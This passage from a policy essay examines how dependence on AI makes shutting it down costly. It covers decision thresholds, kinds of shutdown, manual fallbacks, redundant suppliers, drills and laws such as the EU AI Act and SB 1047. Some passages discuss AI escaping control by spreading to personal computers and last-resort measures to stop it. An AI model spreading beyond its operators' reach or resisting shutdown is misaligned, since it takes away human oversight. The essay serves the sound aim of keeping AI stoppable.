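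Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of $100 trillion, somewhat less than the world economy produces in a year, and that stopping the system is certain to prevent it. If hardly anyone depends on the system and stopping it costs $10 billion, it is worth stopping whenever the probability of catastrophe is above 0.01 per cent. If many people depend on it and stopping it costs $1 trillion, the probability must be above 1 per cent, a hundred times higher, even though the potential loss is the same.

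| Cost of stopping | Probability needed if stopping always works | If it works half the time | If it works one time in ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | 0.01 per cent | 0.02 per cent | 0.1 per cent |
| $100 billion | 0.1 per cent | 0.2 per cent | 1 per cent |
| $1 trillion | 1 per cent | 2 per cent | 10 per cent |

The higher threshold delays action because evidence usually arrives gradually. Suppose officials initially think a system has a 0.002 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. They then receive independent warnings, each ten times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe. The first warning raises their estimate to about 0.02 per cent, the second to 0.2 per cent and the third to just under 2 per cent. They should stop the system after the first warning if stopping it costs $10 billion, but wait for the third if it costs $1 trillion.

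Meanwhile, the chance that stopping will work may fall, perhaps because the system has made irreversible decisions or people have copied it. If that chance has halved by the third warning, the officials need a probability above 2 per cent to act. Their estimate is slightly below that, so they wait for a fourth warning. They have followed the rule correctly at every step, but they compared stopping now only with never stopping, when they should also have asked what they would lose by deciding later.

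Officials may hesitate to shut AI down even when the calculation favours it. If they act whenever the probability of catastrophe is 1 per cent, 99 of every 100 shutdowns will be false alarms. The policy still pays for itself on average, because preventing one loss of $100 trillion covers 100 shutdowns at $1 trillion each. But few governments would survive even two false alarms of that size, and none would survive 99. Barnett and Scher list how to balance false alarms against missed dangers among the problems researchers still have to solve.

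Whoever decides on a shutdown may also bear most of its cost but little of the loss from a catastrophe. Suppose an AI company is worth $500 billion and would lose $10 billion from a shutdown. Its shareholders can't lose more than the $500 billion, however much harm the company does to everyone else. If they consider only their own money, they should shut the system down when the probability of catastrophe is above 2 per cent, which is 200 times the threshold for the world as a whole.

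Dependence also makes the threat of a shutdown less effective. If a company believes that its regulator will shut down any system with more than a 0.01 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, it has a strong reason to keep the risk below that. If it knows that the regulator can't justify a shutdown below 1 per cent, it can let the risk rise to just under 1 per cent without fearing one. It also gains by making itself hard to replace, much as a bank gains from being too big to fail.

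Threats between countries have a similar weakness. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) describes *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), which Schmidt co-wrote, as a plan for deterrence. States would threaten to sabotage each other's AI projects if these became destabilising. This could work only if each state could see what its rivals were doing and disrupt it in time. If a country's own banks and hospitals also rented AI from the data centres it was threatening, carrying out the threat would hurt its own citizens, and its rival would know that.

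However, if the rule covers only a permanent shutdown, it makes shutting down look more expensive than it needs to be. A system that would cost $1 trillion to switch off for a year might cost about $8 billion to switch off for three days. If investigators could find out in that time whether the system was dangerous, a 0.01 per cent chance of catastrophe would be more than enough to justify the pause. In practice the cost would be higher, because backlogs outlast a stoppage, and three days may be too short to learn much. Even so, people can reverse a mistaken pause, but they may not be able to reverse a catastrophe.

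### Who should change their minds because of dependence?

With these numbers, dependence changes the decision only for someone who puts the probability of catastrophe between 0.01 and 1 per cent. Someone who thinks it is 20 per cent should stop the system even if that costs $1 trillion, and someone who thinks it is one in a million should keep it running even if stopping it would cost only $10 billion.

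This helps to explain why people who worry about AI disagree about how much dependence matters. Barnett and Scher think the present course is highly likely to lead to a catastrophe, which could include human extinction. For them, a trillion dollars is a small price. Druzin and colleagues report that most experts who warn of such a catastrophe claim only that the risk is unknown and so can't be dismissed, not that catastrophe is probable. Those experts may well be in the range where dependence changes the answer.

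These estimates are for AI in general, but p should refer to the particular system someone proposes to stop. A person can think AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe this century and also think a faulty customer-service agent has almost no chance of causing one.

Druzin and colleagues want governments to follow the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no excuse for failing to prevent serious harm. The principle is clear when applied to a system that nobody uses yet. Once hospitals and power grids rely on a system, stopping it could also cause serious harm, and nobody can be certain how much. Critics have long objected that the principle can forbid both action and inaction. Dependence strengthens this objection, so the principle is more useful before people rely on a system than afterwards.

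Druzin and colleagues go further and say that if AI ran power grids, communications and the financial system, people might be unable to shut it down without disrupting civilisation. This is true only if all the AI is shut down at once, because these systems do not all rely on the same AI, and some of it is older software unrelated to language models. A Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024 would have required developers to take such disruption into account.

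### Four kinds of shutdown

People who argue about whether AI "can be shut down" often have different events in mind.

| Kind of shutdown | What users lose | How much dependence matters | When it isn't enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollback of one model | Recent improvements | Very little | Earlier versions have the same fault |
| Removal of one provider | That provider's models | It varies with how easily rivals can take over | Rival models are dangerous too |
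| A halt to new training | Future improvements | Little at first | A dangerous model is already in use |
| The end of all AI services | Every function that relies on AI | A great deal | Copies are running outside data centres |

A rollback replaces a model with an earlier or different version, so the service continues. In April 2025, days after releasing an update that made ChatGPT excessively flattering, OpenAI withdrew it and returned users to the previous version. Companies that have built prompts around the newer model may have to rewrite them, but this is usually only a nuisance.

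Some users will object to losing a component even when a replacement performs the same function. When OpenAI introduced GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many people complained that OpenAI restored GPT-4o to paying customers within days. They were attached to it, even though GPT-5 was more capable by most measures. OpenAI could give in because it had no safety reason for the removal, but a company that did have one might face the same complaints.

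Removing a provider is harder, as the Pentagon found. A rival's model can be an excellent fallback for one customer, but the remaining providers may not have enough computing capacity to take on all the customers at once. Suppose three equal companies each use 60 per cent of their capacity. If one closes, the other two can take all its customers. If each uses 80 per cent, the other two can serve only five sixths of the total demand. Computing capacity is expensive, so companies have good reason not to leave much of it idle.

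A halt to new training stops companies from making more powerful models but doesn't require them to withdraw the ones people already use. Barnett and colleagues separate restrictions on training from restrictions on inference (running a finished model) and on post-training (further training that refines a model after its main training). A bank that used a model to answer customers before a halt to training could keep using it afterwards, so dependence on present services is a poor objection to this kind of halt.

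A halt to training would still delay new medicines and other benefits that better models might bring, and companies that had borrowed to build data centres might be unable to repay their loans. A government could come to depend on the AI industry's growth as well as its products. Dependence on growth is different because essential services can continue when investors lose money, whereas switching off a hospital's system may stop one.

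Stopping AI training without disrupting other computing is also difficult in practice. Barnett and Scher warn that the equipment for dangerous AI work has many other uses, and that inspectors may struggle to tell harmless work from dangerous work. If a data centre both trained models and served customers, officials who couldn't tell the two activities apart might have to close it completely. Engineers could avoid this by making chips that can run finished models but can't train new ones efficiently. Barnett and colleagues think putting such chips into use would take significant effort.

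Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. Existing chips would keep working, so current services could continue, and rival states could easily check whether the factories had closed. But services could not expand much, so if demand for AI doubled, customers would have to pay more, use smaller models or go without.

If a dangerous model is already in use, halting training comes too late, and officials have to restrict inference. Barnett and colleagues suggest that some AI services could continue if inspectors could verify what the computers were doing. A government might, for example, let hospitals keep a small model that reads scans while it closed down general-purpose agents. Each exemption would make the shutdown less disruptive, but it would also give somebody a place to hide forbidden work.

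Ending all AI services is the only one of the four that comes close to what Kaczynski described. It would remove functions as well as components, and there would be no rival model to fall back on. Companies that had dismissed their staff would all try to rehire them at the same time. The damage would vary greatly between countries and from year to year, so a country that could withstand such a shutdown in 2026 may not be able to in 2030.

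Shutting down an AI would do even more harm if it had spread beyond data centres. Barnett and colleagues think AI in data centres would be relatively straightforward to shut down, but they are unsure whether anyone could shut down a system running on large numbers of personal computers. The last resorts they list for further research include switching off parts of the electricity grid and using weapons that disable electronics over a wide area. These measures would cause blackouts, which kill people. Most of the harm would then come from people's dependence on electricity, and would occur even if nobody needed the AI.

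### AI depends on people too

A common reply to the dependence objection is that AI depends on people at least as much as they depend on it. People supply the electricity, cooling, repairs and new chips that data centres need. Barnett and Scher call chips a convenient point of control because large numbers of them are easy to detect and count, and only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A government that controlled the chips or the electricity could stop the AI that relied on them.

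AI's dependence on people is a good reply to anyone who says that people lack the means to stop it, but it doesn't make people more willing to use those means. An electricity company depends on workers, fuel and spare parts, and the households it supplies would still lose power if those stopped coming. Similarly, if people and an AI system depend on each other, shutting the system down also harms the people.

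These means are less reliable than they look. Withholding new chips works slowly because existing chips keep running for years. Barnett and Scher add that researchers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer chips, and that more countries may learn to make their own. People might also hand some of the maintenance over to AI. This reply is largely true in 2026, but much of it would no longer be true in the future that worries Kulveit and colleagues, where economies and states no longer need human labour.

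### When the danger is large enough

Another reply is that the cost of stopping hardly matters if the danger is big enough. The rule supports this. If the possible loss were $10,000 trillion instead of $100 trillion, a shutdown costing $1 trillion would be worthwhile even at a probability of 0.01 per cent. Many people would put the loss from human extinction higher still, because they think no sum of money could make up for it.

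If the loss is infinite, however, any probability above zero justifies any shutdown, even of a harmless program that someone vaguely suspects, so the rule can't help anyone decide which systems to stop. It also fails if a shutdown could itself cause a catastrophe, because both choices then risk an enormous loss. The reply is most convincing when the danger is grave, the evidence is specific to one system, and people could recover from the harm the shutdown would do.

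People can accept severe disruption when they see the danger. American officials grounded almost all civilian flights on the morning of September 11, 2001, after they had watched airliners hit buildings. But the early evidence that an AI system is dangerous may only be a worrying test result that experts interpret differently. Barnett and Scher observe that evidence that convinces some people sometimes doesn't convince others at all.

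Barnett and Scher also point out that earlier bans are poor precedents for a halt to AI. Countries agreed to give up biological weapons and phase out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but those technologies offered only modest short-term benefits. AI is likely to be extremely useful to companies and armies before its development has to stop. The countries that would benefit most from a halt may therefore also have to give up the most.

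A halt to training partly avoids this problem because it is cheaper. Suppose it would cost $100 billion, while ending all AI services would cost $10 trillion. If either would certainly prevent a $100 trillion loss, the halt would be worthwhile if the probability of that loss were above 0.1 per cent, and the shutdown only if it were above 10 per cent. Officials who thought the probability was 1 per cent should therefore choose the halt to training.

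But the halt to training can prevent the loss only if it begins before anyone has trained the dangerous model. The evidence is likely to be weakest at that stage, because nobody can test the model or point to any harm it has done. If officials wait until they can study the model, they will know more about the danger, but they will have to take the model away from people who may already be using it.

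## How can the ability to stop an AI system be kept?

Taking a model away from its users does less harm if they can manage without it for a while. An organisation can prepare by keeping another way of doing the work, practising it, and planning how to leave its supplier. Hardly anyone has measured how well these preparations work for AI, so most of the evidence comes from older technologies such as aircraft, hospital computers and power stations.

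### Unplugging by agreement

Winner closes *Autonomous Technology* with several proposals, though he says they have overtones of utopianism and jokes that he may be talking nonsense.

One proposal is to rank technologies lower the more dependency they create. This rule is more useful for choosing between products that do the same job than for comparing technologies in general, where it would favour wells over water mains and candles over electric light, because people come to depend most on the things that serve them best. Suppose a hospital is comparing two AI tools that save doctors equal amounts of time. One summarises the full notes that doctors go on writing. The other listens to consultations and stores only its own summaries, so if the hospital dropped it, there would be no full notes to go back to. The hospital can apply the rule safely because it has not bought either tool yet, but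 this also means it has to guess how its doctors will behave, so it should check again after a year.

Winner also suggests that groups agree in advance to give up a technology, such as the car, television or telephone, for a time. They would note every discomfort, which he compares to an addict's withdrawal, and then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. He recommends the same for factories, schools and public agencies, where he expects "some variety of chaos and confusion" when somebody disconnects a crucial link. He calls the method epistemological Luddism, after the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century, but he wants people to learn from machines rather than smash them. He credits the original Luddites with two sensible tests of a machine, whether it improved the product and whether it improved the work.

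The South Koreans who gave up language models for four working days, and kept diaries, did nearly the same experiment. A trial that short can overstate how much people depend on a tool, because they miss it most in the first few days, before they have relearned the alternative. It can also understate their dependence, since they may get through those days only by putting off the hardest work. A trial should therefore cover a full cycle of the job, which for an accounts department includes the end of a month.

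Winner rules out any shutdown that would endanger life or safety. An office can still turn off its writing assistant for a week, and a shop can turn off its customer-service agent in a quiet month if it brings in extra staff. A hospital shouldn't turn off a tool that spots cancers just to find out how many its doctors miss without it. It could learn much the same by asking doctors to record their verdict on each scan before seeing the AI's.

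His last proposal is much riskier. He writes that people could do the best experiments "simply by refusing to repair technological systems as they break down", and he would "let dying artifice die". His examples of what societies prop up include water supplies, power and sewers, so this is hard to reconcile with his own condition about safety. A town that stops mending its water mains will lose its water through an unplanned breakdown rather than a planned switch-off.

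Refusing to repair software can be worse, because neglected software often keeps running. Websites that ignored the PHP flaws in October 2026 would have stayed online and vulnerable to attack. Letting a system stop working is reasonable only when nobody urgently needs it or a replacement is ready, as when a firm lets its contract for an unreliable chatbot expire. Still, an expensive repair is a good time to consider whether to keep the system.

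### Fallbacks and the skills to use them

A manual fallback needs people who can do the job, the information they work from, and a way for the work to reach them. The information is easy to overlook. If a warehouse records what is on each shelf only in its software, even the most skilled staff can't find the goods when the software is off. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that seemingly separate safeguards can fail together if they rely on the same communications, institutions or sources of information. For instance, when Intercom's voice agent failed, the route to human staff failed too.

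An organisation loses output while it practises. For the warehouse that can ship only 4,000 orders a day by hand, one day's practice takes three days to make up at normal times, but only a third of a day in the quiet season. Practising then is much less disruptive, although it won't show how the staff would cope at Christmas. The manager could also have a few people ship 500 orders by hand every day. That would never cause a backlog, and somebody would soon notice if the paper lists were out of date.

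The evidence that fallbacks work is mostly anecdotal. Hospital emergency departments got through the CrowdStrike outage by using paper, but several New York agencies couldn't rely on their backup systems in the 1977 blackout, probably because nobody had run them for long enough under realistic conditions.

Critics of manual fallbacks reasonably object that unused skills fade, but some fade more than others. NASA researchers tested airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in the early 2010s and found that they could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, even if they rarely flew by hand. The pilots had more trouble with the thinking that automation usually did for them, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. If the same is true of programmers, they should spend their practice time working out why programs fail rather than trying to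 type code faster.

An organisation can also revive a skill it has dropped. The US Naval Academy stopped teaching officers to navigate by the stars, then started again in 2015, partly because the navy feared attacks on satellite navigation. It could do so because some people still knew the method and could teach it. There may be no such people for a job if the last ones to do it without AI retired ten years earlier.

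Regular practice at working without AI greatly reduces output if everybody does it. Suppose employees work without AI for half a day each week and get half as much done in that time. The firm loses 5 per cent of its output, or 12.5 days' work in a year of 250 working days. Now suppose AI stops for 30 working days, and the practice lets staff produce half their usual output instead of a quarter. The firm gains 7.5 days' work. On output alone, the practice makes up for the lost work only if such a long stoppage happens about five times in three years, which is very unlikely. Practice for everybody therefore isn't worthwhile for most firms, but it makes sense for the few jobs whose interruption would hurt somebody, such as reading scans or repairing a water company's software.

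### Two suppliers and the failures they share

Many firms would rather sign up with a second AI provider than train staff to work without AI. If a provider's service is down 0.5 per cent of the time, its customers lose about 44 hours of service a year. If a second provider is equally reliable and the two fail independently, both are down at once for 0.5 per cent of 0.5 per cent of the time, or about 13 minutes a year.

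The two providers' failures may not be independent, because both may rent computers in the same data centre or use the same security software. Suppose one tenth of each provider's failures have a common cause that disables the other provider too. Those shared failures last 0.05 per cent of the year, or about 4.4 hours. The remaining failures overlap by chance for another 11 minutes, for a total of about 4.6 hours. This is still far less than 44 hours, but it is 21 times as long as the overlap calculated by assuming independence.

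| Arrangement | Time each year with no provider working |
|---|---|
| One provider | 44 hours |
| Two providers, no shared failures | 13 minutes |
| Two providers, a tenth of failures shared | 4.6 hours |
| Three providers, a tenth of failures shared by all | 4.4 hours |
| Two providers, a twentieth of failures shared | 2.4 hours |

Adding a third provider saves only about 11 minutes, whereas halving the share of failures that providers have in common saves more than two hours. A firm with two providers should therefore find out what they have in common before it pays for another. That can be difficult, because a provider may not reveal whose computers it rents. Outsiders still don't know, for example, whether the failures of Claude and Grok on 3 September 2026 were connected.

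When many firms rely on the same few suppliers, one failure is more likely to affect many of them at once. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, the three most common suppliers made up 73 per cent of the cloud providers that firms reported and 44 per cent of the model providers, according to CMS's *BoE/FCA*. Even if two banks buy AI products from different companies, both products could run on the same cloud.

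The figures in the table also assume that customers can switch instantly. If the main provider fails 20 times a year and each switch takes 15 minutes, switching can add as much as 5 hours of downtime a year. A firm can reduce this by running both services all the time. Form3, a British payments company, runs its services on several clouds at once, according to *Treasury designates BlackRock, Bloomberg and three more firms as critical third parties* (Wraight, 2026). A firm that does this pays for capacity that is idle on an ordinary day, or does the same work twice. It also has to test its prompts on both models whenever either provider releases a new version.

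A second AI provider protects a firm against losing the first, but not against a decision to stop using AI altogether, because the firm would then lose both at once. The Pentagon could replace Claude with ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, but none of them would have helped if the government had ordered it to stop using language models.

Extra suppliers can even make a system harder to stop. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that additional copies of a hazardous process can make it harder to interrupt. Suppose a badly written instruction causes an AI agent to order the wrong goods, and someone cuts off its model. If the software changes providers automatically, the same instruction goes to another model within seconds and the ordering continues. Engineers can prevent this by giving the stop command priority over the automatic switch, but they have to plan for it beforehand.

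### Exit plans and switch-off drills

An exit plan sets out how an organisation would stop using a supplier or system. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a plan for intervening should identify what people need to stop, who can authorise it, how other components will respond, and which functions must continue by other means. A firm that rents an AI model also needs a list of every program that uses it, copies of its prompts, and a set of test questions with known good answers so that it can try a replacement quickly.

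Writing such a plan takes staff time but little equipment. The main expense is keeping it current, since the list is out of date as soon as another department finds a new use for the model. The evidence for exit plans comes mostly from organisations that lacked one, such as the Post Office. Its trouble with Horizon shows that starting late causes problems, but not that a plan would have made such a tangled system easy to leave.

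A switch-off drill tests the plan by turning the system off on purpose. Around 2011, engineers at the video company Netflix began using a program called Chaos Monkey, which shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when staff were there to deal with the consequences. They later practised losing a whole region of Amazon's cloud. When part of that cloud failed in September 2015, Netflix moved its customers to other regions and was only briefly disrupted. But the drills had not covered every kind of fault, and a different one at Amazon had cut off many Netflix viewers on Christmas Eve 2012.

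Drills can also cause the disaster they are meant to prevent. The Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986 during a test of whether a slowing turbine could power the cooling pumps until emergency generators started. The operators had disabled safety systems and let the reactor's power fall to an unstable level. Chernobyl is an extreme case because the reactor was badly designed, but it supports Winner's condition about safety. An organisation can begin with one team on a quiet afternoon, keep the AI ready to restart, and cancel the drill if anyone is in danger. It should measure how much work people complete without the AI and how long the restart takes, because recovery can take longer than the stoppage.

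People can stop a system sooner if they have practised a fallback. Sienicki and Sienicki note that automatic limits can cut off a system on a warning sign before anyone understands the cause. A company that can answer customers by hand can set such a limit cautiously, since a false alarm means only an hour of slower service. If false alarms closed the company's telephone lines, staff would probably loosen the limit after the second or third one. Under the decision rule, practice makes stopping less disruptive, so a lower probability of harm is enough to justify it.

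### What the law requires

A legislator who wants people to be able to stop an AI system has to secure both the means to stop it and people's ability to live without it. None of the following rules fully secures both.

| Rule | Status in December 2026 | Means to stop | Ability to live with stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 14 of the EU's AI Act | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for high-risk systems | No |
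| The EU's financial resilience law, DORA | Applies now | Yes, for leaving a supplier | Yes for one supplier, not for AI as a whole |
| Britain's regime for critical suppliers to finance | Nine suppliers named | No | Indirectly, through firms' own planning |
| Montana's law on AI in critical infrastructure | In force | Only through a general risk policy | Only through a general risk policy |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in 2024 | Yes, for the largest models | Little: developers would have had to consider disruption |

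The AI Act has the plainest rule about stopping an AI system. The rule, whose current text is in the European Commission's *Article 14*, covers high-risk systems, such as those that help to choose job applicants or form part of medical devices. Whoever oversees such a system must be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or something similar that brings it "to a halt in a safe state". They must also be able to decide not to use it in a particular situation, or to override its output. Both requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves a lot to judgement.

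Many machines are safe when they stand still, but an AI system that adjusts a patient's ventilator can be stopped safely only if a nurse or a simpler program takes over at once. Article 14 requires the provider to supply a stop button, but it doesn't require the hospital to keep enough nurses to take over when someone presses it. Druzin and colleagues call the duty's practical effectiveness debatable.

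The duty isn't binding yet. It was due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It will now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Even then, providers can keep selling a type of system that was already on the market without meeting the new requirements, as long as they don't significantly change its design. The exemption spares companies the cost of rebuilding old products, but people will have had the most time to become dependent on those products.

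The AI Act also addresses direct danger more than dependence. Under the 2026 regulation, a system that only provides efficiency, automation or convenience has no safety function, but it still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger people or property. These rules would not normally require a stop button for an agent that answers most of a shop's customers, however much the shop depended on it.

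The European Union's DORA, *Regulation (EU) 2022/2554* (2022), comes closest to requiring organisations to prepare to keep working after a system is stopped. It has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Under its main duty, as reproduced on the website Springlex, a firm must have an exit strategy for any computer service that supports a critical or important function, and the strategy must allow for the supplier's failure. The firm must also be able to leave the supplier without harming the continuity and quality of its service to clients, according to Unified Compliance, a database of legal requirements.

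A legal duty to plan an exit doesn't ensure that firms can leave. Orbiq, a company that sells a template for exit plans, reports that early inspections led by the European Central Bank repeatedly found strategies that were too generic and untested. Orbiq gains business if banks believe this, but it is plausible, because an untested plan takes little work to write and looks much the same in a file as a good one. DORA's exit strategies also concern one supplier at a time, so a bank can comply by planning to move from one AI provider to another, which would leave it no better prepared for a halt to AI.

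Britain has concentrated on keeping suppliers running. The Treasury can name a company a critical third party if its failure could disrupt many financial firms at once. In July 2026 it named Oracle and the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google and Amazon. In November it added BlackRock, Bloomberg, Bottomline, Broadridge and Form3, as Wraight reports. Three regulators oversee the services on which the financial system relies, but not the companies' other activities. This oversight is meant to reduce the risk from cyberattacks and outages, according to The Express Tribune's *UK to regulate cloud service providers Microsoft, Google and others* (2026).

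Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is on the British list, although cloud companies on it also sell AI. The gap may matter more as banks use AI for more important work. *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms* (Wraight, 2026) reports that a survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority found AI from outside suppliers in 53 per cent of firms' high-materiality systems. Adding AI companies to the list would probably make their services more reliable, but it could also encourage banks to depend on them more, since people tend to drop their fallback when the main system rarely fails. Each bank remains responsible for contingency planning, according to International Adviser's *UK watchdogs to oversee tech providers operating in UK financial services*.

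Montana considered a specific duty to keep AI stoppable but enacted a more general one. Its Right to Compute Act of 2025 mainly limits the government's power to restrict how people use computers. As introduced, the bill would also have required anyone who let AI control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to be able to disable the AI and return control to people, with a fallback and yearly tests. The version that became law instead requires a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised standard. Such a policy could include a manual fallback, but the law doesn't specifically require one.

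California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to be able, before training began, to promptly shut down the training and every copy under their control. This duty did not cover copies that other people had downloaded. Developers would also have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure, but they could have met that requirement by deciding that a shutdown was too disruptive. The clause took dependence into account, but it placed no duties on the hospitals and power companies that would suffer the disruption.

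California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost, without considering whether people used them in risky settings. His objection is reasonable at least when the concern is dependence, because a small model that runs a water supply could be harder to switch off than a huge one that writes advertisements. In 2025 California passed a different law that makes large developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require them to be able to shut a model down.

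### Who pays for being prepared

Competition discourages firms from preparing to work without AI, even when their managers see the value of doing so. Suppose two delivery companies each earn £100 million a year and spend £95 million. If one of them spends another £3 million on spare staff and drills, its profit falls from £5 million to £2 million. The other can use that £3 million to cut its prices and take customers. The prepared company may win them back if AI stops for a month, but it may have gone out of business by then.

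Some customers will pay for resilience, and Form3 promotes its use of several cloud providers as a reason to trust it with payments. But its customers are banks, which have regulators to satisfy and lose money quickly when payments stop. A person ordering shoes is unlikely to ask how the shop would operate without AI. If a rule requires every company in an industry to take the precautions, none can gain an advantage by skipping them, at least over competitors in the same country.

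Left to themselves, firms are also likely to prepare for an outage at one AI provider rather than for a general halt to AI. Such outages are common, so a second provider is useful every year. A general halt may never happen, and one firm's ability to work without AI would do little to make a halt possible, because officials would still worry about all the firms that had not prepared. A firm that keeps this ability pays the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to the public.

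A government could therefore require or pay for manual fallbacks where people's health and safety depend on them, such as in hospitals, water companies and power grids, and test them with regular drills. It could leave most other businesses alone. An advertising agency that couldn't write a slogan for a month without AI would lose money and might close, but that wouldn't endanger people's health or safety.
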